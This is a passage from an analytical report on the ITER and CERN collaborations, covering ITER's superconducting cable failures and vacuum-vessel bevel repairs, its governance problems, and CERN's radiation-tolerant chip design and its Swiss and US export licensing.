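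Bruzzone criticises the acceptance rules for a related reason. Wires differ in how well they withstand sideways pressure, but once production began, agencies accepted each batch based on the current it carried outside a cable. Current-sharing temperatures in the finished cables differed by more than 1 kelvin, and the weakest cable will limit what the coils can do together. Vostner and colleagues give more weight to the SULTAN test that each type of wire had to pass at the start. Both descriptions are accurate. The test kept out wires that did not work in a cable, but it gave companies little reason to exceed the minimum.

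### The cable that wore out

The most serious failure involved a different magnet, the central solenoid, which is a stack of six coils in the middle of the reactor. The United States supplies the coils, and Japan supplies their cable. Unlike the steady current in the toroidal field coils, the solenoid's current changes with every pulse, and its middle coils may have to withstand 60,000 cycles.

Japan tested two trial cables at SULTAN in 2010 and 2011. The first performed unacceptably. The second did better, but its performance was still declining when the test ended. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency, Japan's Domestic Agency, cut open the first cable and found that the magnetic force had pushed the whole cable to one side of its jacket and that some strands had buckled or cracked.

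The ITER Organization responded with a research programme, supported by the American agency and Oxford Superconducting Technology. The programme cost €1.1 million, according to the ITER Organization's *Robustness of ITER's solenoid conductor confirmed*. The team made four versions of the cable, which differed in the copper content of the wire and in the twist pitch, the length over which a bundle of strands makes one full turn. In the original design, the smallest bundles had a pitch of 45 millimetres. One new version had a pitch of 22 millimetres and another 110.

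Only the short-pitch version held up. Researchers at Florida State University then examined strands from all four cables under microscopes. In the part of the cable exposed to the strongest field, they found many broken filaments in the other three versions and none in the short-pitch one. Tightly twisted strands support each other, so they have less room to bend.

These cables had used the American company's internal-tin wire. Japan repeated the test with bronze wire from three Japanese companies, and the short pitch worked for all three. The American company had thus helped find a solution that let its Japanese competitors qualify, without either side needing the other's wire recipe.

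The new design's tighter twist dented the strands where they crossed, although Japanese tests showed that dents of less than a quarter of a millimetre did almost no harm. *Impact of Cable Twist Pitch on T-cs-Degradation and AC Loss* also reports that energy losses in a changing field were several times higher than with the original pitch. ITER decided that it was too late to use the short pitch in the toroidal field cable, which was already in production.

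### What the makers had to disclose

To find the cause, the makers had to let laboratories cut up their cable and wire. Devred and colleagues also published the twist pitches, how much empty space each cable contained, and the strands' copper content and current capacity. These details go well beyond interface data, but they describe the product. The published accounts do not explain how the companies assembled, drew or softened the wire.

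That was probably enough because the fault lay in the cable's layout, which ITER had specified. The idea of a short pitch was not secret either, because French researchers had been recommending it since the early 1990s.

A partner can keep its process private most easily while its product works. When faults appeared in the wire itself, investigators looked further into the makers' processes. Several companies had trouble keeping the copper in their wire pure enough after heat treatment. Investigators examined how clean the wire was before plating, the condition of the furnaces and the length of the treatment. Three companies had to change their treatment. Two cut the hottest stage from 200 hours to 100, and the third lowered the temperature. Devred and colleagues published these findings for everyone's benefit, without naming the companies.

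### How newcomers caught up

Before ITER, the world produced about 15 tonnes of niobium-tin wire a year, and at the height of the project it produced around 100. Three of the eight wire makers, in China, South Korea and Russia, were new to the business. According to Devred and colleagues, their governments had set them up to meet ITER's needs. Vostner and colleagues found that all three controlled their processes as well as the established companies did.

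More countries therefore had the know-how at the end than at the beginning. It matters how they got it. A company can learn from its own research and mistakes while making a product. It can learn from what its partners choose to share. Or it can take a partner's secrets, for instance by copying confidential files or persuading an engineer to talk.

Some companies learned by making the wire, getting more usable wire from each billet as their workers gained experience with the drawing machines. Researchers from China, South Korea and Russia had published work on their own niobium-tin wire by 2008, when large-scale production was only beginning. The eight different wire layouts suggest that the newcomers did not simply copy an established product, although a company could have taken a rival's method for one step and still used its own layout.

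Suppliers, agencies and ITER staff also met twice a year from 2008 to exchange information and experience, according to Cold Facts' *ITER Superconductor Production Nears Completion* (2015). The testing programme may have helped newcomers even more, because it gave them a precise target, reliable measurements and an outside laboratory that could tell them when something was wrong. Devred and colleagues say the independent checks found problems that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. A new company working alone might have needed years to develop tests of that quality.

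No one appears to have publicly alleged that any of the wire makers stole a partner's process. This is weak evidence that no theft occurred, because companies often keep quiet about thefts and may never discover them. But the arrangement gave the makers little access to each other's processes. The wire factories in China and the United States worked for different agencies and could not see each other's entries in the database.

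### What China gained

China made the smallest share of the toroidal field cable but had other work on the magnets. Western Superconducting Technology also made wire from niobium-titanium, an easier material, for most of ITER's other coils. The institute of plasma physics in Hefei (ASIPP) set up a line for putting cable into jackets. China also took on the correction coils and the feeders that bring current and coolant to the magnets. It had to build or expand factories for this work, and its membership in ITER guaranteed them an order.

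China already had experience with superconducting magnets. ASIPP had completed EAST, a fusion machine that uses them, in 2006, before ITER's members began making parts. But EAST used niobium-titanium, so the niobium-tin work added new experience.

Chinese researchers later applied the main lesson of the solenoid failure. In *Metallographic investigation of first full-size high-Jc Nb3Sn cable-in-conduit conductor*, Dai, Liu and colleagues describe a full-size cable for fusion magnets, made with the short twist pitch and a higher-performance wire. They tested it at SULTAN and saw no decline in its current-sharing temperature under repeated loading. This was a legitimate use of ITER's results, which were published and which the annex was meant to spread.

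China has since begun building BEST, another superconducting fusion machine, in Hefei. ITER very likely helped prepare the industry behind it, but no public account seems to separate ITER's contribution from that of China's own research, so it is hard to say how much later China would have been ready without ITER.

Other members gained too. Some of the knowledge came from Russia, where engineers first showed in the mid-1990s that they could pull a long cable into a steel jacket. Five members then built their own jacketing lines, each 800 to 1,000 metres long. Bruzzone argues that the amount of cable did not justify five lines and that the members built them for strategic reasons. He also says that dividing the orders kept prices high. Vostner and colleagues report that wire cost €600 to €700 per kilogram under some contracts and around €400 under others, and that national considerations affected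 who got the work.

The members paid for this duplication partly because they wanted the skills. Export controls and confidential databases can keep one member's process from another, but they do not stop a member from developing its own. A government that wants to prevent a rival from becoming able to make a component has to keep that component out of the rival's share of the work. ITER's members instead included niobium-tin wire in their rivals' shares.

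## ITER's vacuum vessel: what divided manufacture cost

ITER could judge each company's superconducting cable separately, but the sectors of the reactor's vacuum vessel also have to fit each other, because welders must join them into one airtight chamber. Korea and Europe shared the manufacturing, and the first three sectors to arrive had edges too far out of shape for the welding machines.

### Nine sectors, two makers

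The vacuum vessel is the double-walled steel ring in which the fusion reaction will take place. It will be 19.4 metres across and 11.4 metres high, and will weigh about 5,200 tonnes without the equipment inside it. It is the reactor's first nuclear safety barrier, so the French regulator has a say in how ITER welds it.

Each of the nine sectors covers 40 degrees of the ring and weighs about 440 tonnes. Europe was originally to make seven and Korea two. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* reports that Korea agreed in 2016 to take over two of Europe's sectors, leaving Europe with five and Korea with four. India supplied the shielding between the walls, and Russia and Korea made the ports.

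Fusion for Energy, the European Union's Domestic Agency, hired an Italian consortium in 2010 under a contract worth almost €300 million. The parties expected the work to take six years, but it took 16. According to OKDIARIO's *Europa tardó 16 años en fabricar su parte de la cámara* (2026), the last sector reached the site on 2 October 2026, and the five European sectors required more than two million hours of work and 750 kilometres of welds. Bellesia attributes the European delays to technical difficulties, trouble with suppliers and the need to develop new ways of welding and inspecting the steel.

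On site, workers combine each sector with thermal shield panels and two magnet coils to form a module, and a crane lowers the module into the reactor pit. Welders will then join neighbouring sectors with splice plates, strips of steel cut to fit each gap. The plates can make up for some differences in size, according to NS Energy. In *Preparing for the challenges of vacuum vessel welding*, the ITER Organization expected the welding to take about 200 people at least four years. In 2012 it gave the job to a Spanish company, ENSA, under a separate €74.5 million contract.

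### Edges out of shape

The bevels on ITER's vessel, which are the edges prepared for welding, have to be accurate because automatic machines will weld in a narrow gap. In the first three sectors, the bevels varied too much in thickness and strayed from their planned line, and in some places the inner and outer bevels were too close together. *Recovery of ITER Sector Modules from Critical Issues* (Noh, Rodilla Hoyo and colleagues) explains that the welding machines could not have adjusted to such irregular edges and that, in places, the tools would have hit the vessel.

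The factory built each sector by welding four segments together. In slides also titled *Recovery of ITER Sector Modules from Critical Issues*, Noh (2025) traces the fault to the order of work. The factory machined the bevels on the separate segments and then welded them without allowing for the steel to shrink. Noh and colleagues conclude that makers should machine the bevels last.

All three sectors must have come from Korea, because Europe's deliveries began only about two years before they ended in October 2026. The fault therefore did not begin as a mismatch between Korean and European measurements. By 2025 ITER had repaired or was repairing the bevels of six sectors. Korea made only four, so the fault also affected at least two European sectors.

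### The regulator's hold

ITER needs permission from ASN, France's nuclear safety authority, before it starts assembling the reactor inside the cryostat, the large tank that surrounds it. ITER applied in February 2021. ASN declined to give permission and listed seven reasons in its letter of 25 January 2022, *Demande d’engagement de l’assemblage des équipements du tokamak à l’intérieur du cryostat*.

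Only one concerned the bevels. Because the two sectors then on site were the wrong shape, ASN could not be sure that ITER's methods for making and checking the welds would work. The other reasons concerned the following:

- a higher expected neutron dose than the design limit
- radiation maps that did not show how ITER would limit workers' exposure
- unfinished shielding
- uncertainty about how much radioactive material an accident could release
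- a model of the building that left out recent changes in weight, and the fact that the foundation slab had come away from some of its earthquake bearings
- loads missing from that model, such as an extreme earthquake

These were mainly questions about the overall design and safety case, which are the central organisation's responsibility, so dividing the vessel between two makers does not explain most of the hold.

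ASN also urged ITER not to do anything to the faulty sectors that would be hard to reverse. ITER lowered its first module into the pit in May 2022 anyway, planning to repair the bevels there, and later had to take it out. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* describes ASN's halt as brief, but ITER's relations with the regulator took longer to recover. In *Progress of ITER, and some perspectives on fusion* (2025), Pietro Barabaschi, ITER's Director-General since 2022, lists "issues of trust with regulator" among the problems he was still dealing with at the time of an October 2023 conference.

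### Cracked pipes on the thermal shield

The module came out of the pit because of a different fault, in the thermal shield, a layer of cooled panels that protects the very cold magnets from the vessel's heat. In December 2021, tests found leaks in cooling pipes on three parts of the shield. The pipes had cracked because chlorides left over from silver-coating the panels had corroded steel already under stress from welding.

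The leaks were all in about one kilometre of pipe around the vessel's ports. But in September 2022 investigators found shallow cracks in the other 23 kilometres. ITER decided to replace all the pipes because nobody can reach the shield once it sits between the vessel and the magnets.

ITER removed the module in July 2023 and took it apart, although it expected this to cause a delay of about three years. Removing the module also made the bevels easier to repair, since the pit had little room for the tools. The two repairs overlapped so much that it is hard to say how many months of the delay were due to the vessel alone.

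To repair the shield, companies stripped off the pipes, milled two millimetres from the surface beneath them and attached new pipes of a more resistant steel. They polished the panels instead of coating them with silver. ITER also ordered some new shield panels in case the repair failed. Some of the old panels corroded further on their way to the repair company, after a customs inspection left them standing in humid air at a port.

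### Repairing the bevels

Engineers scanned the bevels and built a computer model accurate to within a tenth of a millimetre. Welders then filled the low places with metal, and machinists cut down the high ones. Heat from adding metal could have bent the sector further, so the engineers added metal only where cutting was not enough. In the worst places, the welders rebuilt the edge through the plate's full 60-millimetre thickness. Sector 6 needed about 24 kilograms of added metal.

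The sectors were too big to send back to a factory, so the team developed portable milling machines that clamped onto them. Sector 8 was the most distorted. Both stands that hold a sector upright were in use, so workers had to repair Sector 8 while it was lying down, and they had no equipment designed to turn it over.

The first two repairs were complete by August 2024, and assembly resumed the next month. According to the Ukrainian news report *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла* (24tv.ua), the bevel repairs took three years and finished in 2026. ITER does not seem to have published their total cost.

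Assembly has since sped up. According to the ITER Organization's *Two-thirds of ITER tokamak core now in place* (2026), the project was almost six months ahead of its new schedule in July 2026, when the sixth module went into the pit. *«Искусственное Солнце» собирают по сантиметрам* (2026), from a Russian technology site, reports that the seventh lift took place on 25 and 26 November. It was the first time the team had lowered a module between two others, with gaps of about five centimetres on each side. ITER plans to install the last two modules by the second quarter of 2027, and still has to weld most of the ring.

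### The 2013 management assessment

ITER's managers knew that dividing the vessel was risky long before the bevels arrived. William Madia, a former director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, led ITER's biennial management assessment in 2013. The Council restricted who could read the report, but someone leaked its summary, which warned that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control".

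According to Science (2014), the reviewers found that the Council acted only when its members were unanimous, and that this had badly affected costs and the schedule. Political considerations often influenced the members' votes. When a Domestic Agency disagreed with the central organisation, it sometimes used its government's delegates to the Council to put pressure on the organisation. The reviewers also blamed an excess of managers, which resulted partly from filling posts in proportion to each member's funding.

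Some of the criticism had less to do with the treaty. Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014) reported that the reviewers called the leadership weak and said it lacked urgency. There was no credible schedule. The Director-General, Osamu Motojima, said that he had sometimes been unable to appoint the best people because of their nationality. Robert Iotti, the Council's chair, replied that Motojima had the power to appoint them but had not always been willing to resist political pressure.

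The Council approved reforms in response to all 11 recommendations and replaced Motojima with Bernard Bigot, who had run France's atomic energy commission. In *Nuclear physics pull together for fusion*, Bigot used the vacuum vessel as his example of what had gone wrong. The two contractors used different manufacturing techniques and tolerances. Each had to make its own trial pieces and prove its own methods, and a change to one component affected others. ITER, the agencies and their suppliers repeatedly discussed these changes, which had cost tens of millions of euros by 2015.

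Bigot thought it was too late to give the vessel to a single maker. He set up a joint team from ITER and the Domestic Agencies to anticipate assembly problems, and a board on which the central managers and the heads of the agencies met at least monthly. These measures did not prevent the faulty bevels. In atw's *ITER is a First of a Kind research facility* (2022), Barabaschi still gave better integration with the Domestic Agencies as his main objective.

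### The new schedule

In 2024 ITER replaced the schedule it had adopted in 2016. The ITER Organization (2024) gave these dates:

| Stage | 2016 schedule | 2024 schedule |
|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2025, a brief low-energy test | 2034, the start of 27 months of research with a more complete machine |
| Fusion with deuterium alone | About 2035 | 2035 |
| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 |
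| Start of operation with deuterium and tritium | 2035 | 2039 |

ITER's main goal, running on deuterium and tritium, has been delayed by four years. News reports often gave the delay as a decade by comparing 2025 with 2034, but the test planned for 2025 had little scientific value, and the new plan combines steps that the old one kept separate.

Barabaschi said that the delay would add €5 billion to the project's cost, a figure that covers much more than the repairs. In-kind contributions also make ITER's total cost hard to calculate. In 2014, American estimates of the cost of the country's 9.1 percent share ranged from $3.9 billion to $6.5 billion. The lower estimate included $1 billion for an expected delay of three to four years, so delay raised a member's costs even when its own parts were on time.

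### How much did division contribute?

Slides by Becoulet, of the ITER Organization, attribute the new schedule to late deliveries (including the vessel), poor quality, trouble with the regulator, the pandemic and unrealistic plans, but do not show how much each contributed.

By early 2014, ITER's expected completion date had moved from 2016 to 2020 and its estimated cost had tripled to at least €16 billion, although large parts had not yet begun to arrive. The pandemic cannot have caused any of that. Physics Today's *ITER appears unstoppable despite recent setbacks* reports that project leaders first warned in 2020 that they could not meet the 2025 date. ASN had not yet objected to the bevels and the shield had not yet leaked, so both faults added to an existing delay.

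Weld shrinkage inside each sector caused the fault in the bevels, and sectors from both Korea and Europe needed repair. This is evidence against blaming the division of manufacture between them, which Bigot had warned about. A single maker using the same order of work could have spoiled all nine sectors. Different members can also make parts that fit together. For the steel cases around the magnets, Korea made one half and Japan the other, and the halves met to within a fraction of a millimetre.

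The division between machining and welding may have mattered more. The companies that machined the bevels worked for the Domestic Agencies, while ENSA, which had to weld them, worked for ITER. A company responsible for both jobs would have had a strong reason to check the edges after its last factory weld. This explanation fits what happened, but no public investigation seems to have tested it.

ITER often points out that the reactor is the first of its kind. That helps explain why the European contract took 16 years and why ASN and ITER struggled to agree on safety. It is a weaker excuse for the two faults found on site, because manufacturers have long known that welding shrinks steel and that chlorides can crack it.

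Management was also partly to blame. Barabaschi has referred to ITER's "historically inadequate project execution performance", and Michel Claessens (2022), a former ITER spokesman turned critic, accuses the central organisation of serious mismanagement. But the members had given that organisation limited authority and tied its senior posts to nationality, so weak management resulted partly from how they divided the project.

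Dividing manufacture in kind probably did more harm by slowing decisions than by causing defects. Bigot's figure of tens of millions of euros for the vessel is small compared with the €5 billion added in 2024, although it excludes later repairs and the cost of delaying the whole project.

### Work for the members' own industries

The main defence of in-kind contributions is that members would not have paid for ITER unless their own companies got work from it. In 2014 US Senator Dianne Feinstein threatened to remove the $150 million requested for ITER for the following year. She might have been even harder to persuade if most of the money had gone to factories abroad. Bigot acknowledged that the system had trained specialists and created jobs in the member states, but thought its disadvantages outweighed its benefits.

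This is a good argument for giving every member some work, but a weaker one for splitting one vessel between two members, because Europe could have made all nine sectors while Korea earned the same credit for other work.

However, having a second maker meant that ITER had someone to take over work and more people who knew how to do it. When Korea took over two European sectors in 2016, it already had a production line for them. Europe also learned from Korea's experience. In Genova24's *Fusion For Energy, l'Europa consegna l'ultimo settore del Vacuum Vessel di Iter* (2026), the director of Fusion for Energy, Marc Lachaise, credits this experience with helping his agency to finish. He also says that such knowledge is decisive in the race to develop fusion.

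### What ITER could not order

ITER could specify the finished shape of a bevel and refuse a sector that did not meet its requirements, but refusing one meant waiting years for a replacement. Someone had to change the order of work in the factory to correct a fault earlier.

The factories worked for the Domestic Agencies, so ITER could not order them to leave the bevels until last. To get the Italian companies to do so, ITER had to persuade Fusion for Energy, unless the procurement arrangement already required it. Fusion for Energy then had to agree the change and its price with the companies. In Korea, ITER would have had to go through the Korean agency.

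The interface data would not have revealed the problem either. A drawing of the finished bevel gives its thickness and position, but not whether the factory will cut it before or after the last weld, which is manufacturing know-how. ITER's inspectors checked the quality of parts during manufacture, so they may have known the order of work, but there seems to be no public account of what they saw or whether they objected. ITER could have asked when the bevel would be cut without learning the welding settings or anything else a competitor would want.

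## CERN: open results and licensed radiation-tolerant chips

ITER's members protect their manufacturing know-how partly because they hope to build a fusion industry on it. CERN studies elementary particles, which have no commercial market, and its member states agreed from the start to publish its findings. CERN therefore has few secrets to protect, but it still needs licences to ship some of the electronics in its detectors.

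### No military work, and published results

Article II of CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* limits the organisation to "nuclear research of a pure scientific and fundamental character" and closely related work. CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its experimental and theoretical results or otherwise make them generally available.

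CERN avoids most export control problems by publishing its results, because American law does not restrict published information. A physicist in Beijing can read a CERN paper on the day it appears, and neither CERN nor the paper's authors need a licence.

Article II does not restrict how readers use CERN's results. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025) notes that the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), an international laboratory in Dubna, Russia, declares that its own results may be used only for peaceful purposes. ITER's members made each other a similar promise. Such a promise can bind a partner who receives a drawing, but CERN could hardly hold every reader of a physics journal to one.

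Article II also binds only CERN, so a university can take part in a CERN experiment and still do military research of its own. Because the article covers experimental and theoretical results but does not mention engineering designs, CERN can arguably keep a chip's layout confidential.

### Staff, users and their access

CERN recruits salaried staff from all its member states. It also hosts associated members of the personnel, who may receive a subsistence allowance instead of a salary. Many of these are users, the physicists and engineers who work on CERN's experiments but are employed by a university or laboratory elsewhere.

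Many users come from institutes outside the member states. In December 2024, CERN (2024) counted 2,101 users from institutes in the United States, 472 from China, 229 from Japan, 49 from Taiwan and 18 from Iran. Another 305 came from JINR, although CERN had by then ended its cooperation with Russia itself. These figures go by the institute's location, so a Chinese citizen employed by a German university counts under Germany.

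Users register through their home institutes and receive an access card and a computing account. To enter the tunnels and detector caverns, they also need safety training, permission and usually a dosimeter to measure their radiation exposure. These requirements are meant to prevent accidents rather than protect secrets. Members of an experiment share unpublished data and draft papers with each other, whatever country they come from, while outsiders generally wait for publication.

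CERN would struggle to run its experiments if the physics were under export control. Thousands of users come and go, and the American provisions for a foreign employer's regular staff do not cover them. CERN might therefore need a separate licence for many of its users before they could read a colleague's notes.

### Parts from outside, and the magnet that moved

CERN's member states pay mainly in cash, but much of the equipment for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), its largest accelerator, was contributed in kind. Universities built parts of the detectors in their own workshops. Fermilab in the United States and KEK in Japan supplied the inner triplets, groups of magnets that squeeze the beams just before they collide.

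In March 2007, supports inside a Fermilab magnet broke while engineers were pressure-testing one of these triplets in the LHC tunnel. The pressure had pushed the magnet lengthwise, and the supports were too weak to hold it. Fermilab's designers had not allowed for this force, and reviewers had missed the mistake in several engineering reviews. Fermilab and CERN designed a reinforcement that workers could install in the tunnel, and a repaired triplet passed the test that July.

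This was a failure at an interface, because the supports had to withstand a load that arose only when CERN installed and tested the magnet. Secrecy does not explain it, since no export rule prevented Fermilab from knowing the test pressure and the reviewers could examine the design. The engineers had the information they needed and overlooked a basic calculation. With ITER's vacuum vessel, by contrast, the central organisation had less control over what happened in the factories.

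### Why governments control radiation-tolerant chips

Chips close to the LHC's beams must survive radiation doses that would ruin ordinary electronics. Anelli, Campbell and colleagues (1999), in *Radiation Tolerant VLSI Circuits in Standard Deep Submicron CMOS Technologies*, expected the ten-year dose to chips in the experimental caverns to range from less than 10,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) in the mildest places to 30 million in the worst.

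Entry 3A001.a.1.a of the control lists covers chips designed or rated to withstand a total dose of 500,000 rads or more. The most heavily irradiated parts of the LHC's detectors need chips that can withstand 60 times that dose. One of CERN's newer chips, which regulates power inside detectors, tolerates more than 150 million rads, according to Anelli (2025) in *CERN Advanced Electronics*. CERN has installed well over a million radiation-hard chips in the LHC.

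Missiles may need radiation-tolerant chips to survive a nearby nuclear explosion, and satellites need them to withstand years of radiation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Clarification of Controls on Radiation Hardened Integrated Circuits* (2024) calls the most strategic kinds of this hardware "critical to the nation's security and defense". It adds that the Defense Department set up a council in 2018 to make sure the department could keep buying them.

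A nuclear explosion delivers its radiation in a burst, and the control lists set a separate limit for that. CERN's classification concerns only the total dose. A chip that survives ten years in a detector might still fail in a burst, so the classification does not prove that the chip would work in a warhead, though it could well be useful in a military satellite.

### How ordinary chip factories met CERN's needs

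In the early 1990s a few manufacturers offered special processes for making radiation-hard chips. Several groups of particle physicists tried them, mostly without success. In 1997 a large collaboration called RD49 began studying whether commercial processes would work instead (Faccio, 2006, *Radiation tolerance of commercial 130nm technologies for High Energy Physics Experiments*).

Radiation does much of its damage in a chip's silicon dioxide insulating layers. It knocks electrons loose and leaves positive charges, some of which stay trapped. These trapped charges change the voltage at which a transistor switches and can let current leak through it when it should be off.

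By the mid-1990s, commercial manufacturers had thinned the oxide under the transistor's gate, the electrode that switches the transistor on and off, to about five nanometres. Such a thin layer traps very little charge, which makes the transistor more tolerant of radiation. The manufacturers wanted better chips for ordinary customers, and the radiation tolerance was a by-product.

The thicker oxide at the edges of a transistor still trapped charge and opened a path for current to leak. CERN's designers therefore used enclosed transistors, in which the gate forms a closed ring around one of the two terminals. Current between the terminals has to pass under the thin gate oxide, because there is no edge to leak along. The designers also surrounded parts of the circuit with guard rings, strips of treated silicon that block leaks between neighbouring transistors.

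Anelli and colleagues tested this approach in a commercial process with 0.25-micrometre features, to which the factory had added no radiation protection. After 30 million rads, the enclosed transistors did not leak, and their switching voltage had shifted by less than a tenth of a volt. After 100 million rads, one kind of electrical noise had increased by 15 percent in one type of transistor and 7 percent in the other, which was acceptable for CERN's detectors.

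None of the underlying technology was secret. Engineers had used enclosed transistors in the 1970s, but the thick gate oxides of that period limited how much radiation the chips could tolerate. Thin oxides made the layout far more useful.

Standard digital circuits built this way needed 1.5 to 3.5 times the area of the same circuits with normal transistors. However, special radiation-hard processes were some generations behind the best commercial ones. The new circuits were still up to 3.2 times more compact than those made in an ordinary process two generations older, and a basic switching circuit used a tenth of the power.

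Designers also lacked a software library, which normally comes with a commercial process, because no manufacturer supplied one for enclosed transistors. CERN helped develop one and organised a service through which institutes could order chips from a single manufacturer. By 2005 more than 20 institutes had shared production runs, and the manufacturer had made over 2,000 wafers, the silicon discs that are cut into chips.

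### Did export rules drive the choice?

European satellite companies advertised products without American parts partly to avoid ITAR, so one might expect CERN to have had the same motive. The evidence points elsewhere. Faccio gives these reasons for abandoning the special processes:

- Too few of the chips worked.
- Large batches did not withstand radiation reliably.
- The chips cost too much.
- Manufacturers discontinued processes or closed factories.
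- The circuits did not handle analogue signals very well.

Faccio's list does not include export limits. Some LHC projects needed more than 100,000 cheap, low-power chips, so the practical reasons were strong enough on their own. Because he was addressing engineers, he may have left out legal difficulties that someone in CERN's purchasing office would have mentioned. Export rules could have added to the trouble, but there is no good evidence that they were decisive.

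CERN was still subject to export licensing when it used the commercial process. *Current status of rad tol design*, an undated slide on the 0.25-micrometre process, lists export licences alongside CERN's purchase contract and names the United States, Japan and Canada. It does not specify what each licence covered.

The same slide lists 11 authorised design centres, which were CERN and other institutes in Europe and the United States. None were in China or Russia. This may simply reflect which institutes had enough chip designers, but it also meant that fewer places handled the manufacturer's design information. Chip manufacturers usually require customers to keep such information confidential, so even CERN could not publish it.

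### A published method, a controlled chip

CERN's designers published their method for drawing enclosed transistors, so anyone may read it. A chip that uses the method to withstand more than 500,000 rads still falls under export control, because the exclusion for published information does not cover objects made with it.

The design of a particular chip falls between the two. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Radiation Hardened Integrated Circuits FAQs*, a factory's standard process does not become controlled just because a customer uses it for a radiation-hard chip. But if the factory adds special steps to reach the controlled level, those steps may be controlled, and so may the chip's design data. CERN leaves the factory's process unchanged and builds the protection into the chip's layout. Unpublished layout files could therefore be the project's most sensitive information,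 if American rules apply to them.

A chip's classification also depends on what its designer intended, so two chips that survive the same dose can be classified differently. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 rule, an ordinary commercial chip keeps its less strict classification even if the American government tests it and finds that it withstands the controlled dose. The rule is for chips that the American government buys or tests and does not cover CERN's purchases.

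Governments may find the distinction harder to maintain as commercial chips improve. Faccio tested 130-nanometre processes from three manufacturers. Their ordinary transistors tolerated radiation better than those of the previous generation but still leaked current, most of all after 1 to 5 million rads. He concluded that designers still needed special layouts for reliable protection at those doses, which are above the export-control threshold of 500,000 rads.

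### Shipping a chip from Geneva

CERN applies for export permits to SECO, Switzerland's State Secretariat for Economic Affairs. CERN's instructions *Meyrin_exp_US*, printed in October 2024, cover goods leaving its Swiss site permanently for any country or temporarily for countries outside the European Union.

The sender files a shipping request and classifies the item. For a radiation-tolerant chip, or a module containing one, the sender enters 3A001.a.1.a and declares that the material will not be used for missiles. For a field-programmable gate array, a chip that the user configures after buying it, the sender has to look up the classification of that model. The destination then determines the licence:

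| Shipment | Swiss licence | What the sender must do |
|---|---|---|
| Any dual-use goods to one of 29 listed countries, temporarily or permanently | General licence 8047580 | Attach the licence and cite it in the description of the goods |
| Radiation-tolerant chips to most other countries, temporarily | Extraordinary general licence 8042828 | Do the same, and be ready to prove that the goods came back |
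| Permanent exports to other countries, and other controlled goods going there | An individual licence | Attach an end-user certificate, after which a CERN specialist applies to SECO |

The 29 countries include the United States, Japan, South Korea, Turkey, Ukraine and most of western Europe, but not all of CERN's members. LHC Closer's *CERN in short* lists Estonia, Israel, Romania, Serbia, Slovakia and Slovenia as members, and none of them is among the 29. CERN would therefore need an individual licence to give a controlled chip to a university in Bucharest, although Romania helps to govern the laboratory, but could send the same chip to Buenos Aires under its general licence because Argentina is one of the 29.

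If the goods need no permit, the person technically responsible for the shipment may have to sign CERN's *Technical explanation on the classification*. The signatory certifies having compared the goods with five Swiss control lists and that no sanctions apply. The check depends heavily on one person's knowledge of the item. NASA's unlicensed shipment to Russia in 1997 began with a wrong classification that others accepted.

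On 11 November 2024 SECO granted CERN an individual licence to send two front-end boards, which process signals from a detector, to the Universidad Iberoamericana in Mexico City. SECO's *Permis d'exportation pour des biens industriels No. 8049778* (2024) lists their value as 160 Swiss francs. The low price did not exempt the boards, because their classification depends on what they can do. The permit names the recipient and the carrier, and CERN may not transfer it to anyone else. It lasts two years, with one possible extension, and SECO can withdraw it if the conditions for granting it no longer hold.

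### Chips on loan to China

The temporary licence was the important one for Chinese institutes. SECO's *Licence générale extraordinaire d'exportation LGE No. 8042828* (2023) covered all but some countries, and China was not among the exceptions, as long as the chips returned to CERN. An institute in Beijing could receive chips, test them or mount them on a circuit board, and send them back to Geneva without an individual Swiss licence. If the institute wanted to keep some as spares, CERN had to apply for an individual licence and supply an end-user certificate.

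Shipments to recipients that were military or connected with arms also needed an individual licence. This might have affected a Chinese university that does both particle physics and military research, depending on how SECO interpreted the connection. The licence did not allow anything that Swiss sanctions prohibited. It also excluded Armenia, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Moldova and Uzbekistan. SECO gave no reason, but all five are former Soviet republics, so it may have feared that goods would pass through them to Russia.

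SECO could ask for proof that the chips had come back. A shipper returning them was supposed to cite the date and reference number of the original shipment so that CERN could match the two. These records show whether a chip was returned, but not how it was used in the meantime. An institute with the right equipment could examine a borrowed chip under a microscope and copy parts of its layout, so temporary export does less to prevent someone from learning from the chips than to prevent someone from building them into a missile.

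The licence expired on 7 March 2025, and there seems to be no public record of what replaced it. droit-bilingue.ch's *Goods Control Ordinance* (2016) allows SECO to grant extraordinary general licences for countries outside the list, so CERN may have obtained a new one. Otherwise, it would need an individual licence for each loan to China.

### When CERN also needs an American licence

Even with a Swiss licence, CERN may need one from the US Commerce Department. If the EAR apply to a radiation-tolerant chip, sending it to China normally requires a licence because of the chip's classification. The US list controls these chips for national security reasons and, in some cases, for missile technology reasons.

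The EAR still cover an American-made chip when CERN sends it on from Geneva, but they cover a foreign-made chip only in certain cases, such as when its maker used certain American technology. CERN has bought from both American and foreign companies. Timepix3, a particle-imaging chip developed by a CERN-led consortium in 2013, used a process from the American company IBM, while Timepix4, from 2019, used one from TSMC in Taiwan, according to Anelli. Moving to a foreign manufacturer can therefore remove the need for an American licence, but CERN has to check each chip.

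CERN largely leaves people who know the electronics to work out whether an export needs a Commerce licence. In its instructions, it tells the sender to attach one if required and to ask the experiment's electronics coordinator for a copy of any existing licence, but it doesn't explain how to determine whether one is needed. Whenever a Commerce licence is required, the sender must mark the shipment as temporary, even for the 29 listed countries, where the Swiss licence alone would let the recipient keep the chip.

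## Russian staff and parts in the three projects after February 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. From March, CERN exchanged no equipment with institutes in Russia, although it could lend radiation-tolerant chips to an institute in Beijing. By the end of 2024, CERN had ended all cooperation with the Russian state. ITER kept Russia as a full member, and NASA began flying cosmonauts to the Space Station on American capsules.

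### CERN lets its agreement expire

Russian institutes took part in CERN's work under a cooperation agreement, and Russia had observer status on the Council. At a special session on 8 March 2022, the Council condemned the invasion of Ukraine, suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new collaborations with Russian institutes (CERN Courier, *Council responds to Russia's invasion of Ukraine*, 2022). The resolution (CERN, 2022) needed the votes of two-thirds of all member states.

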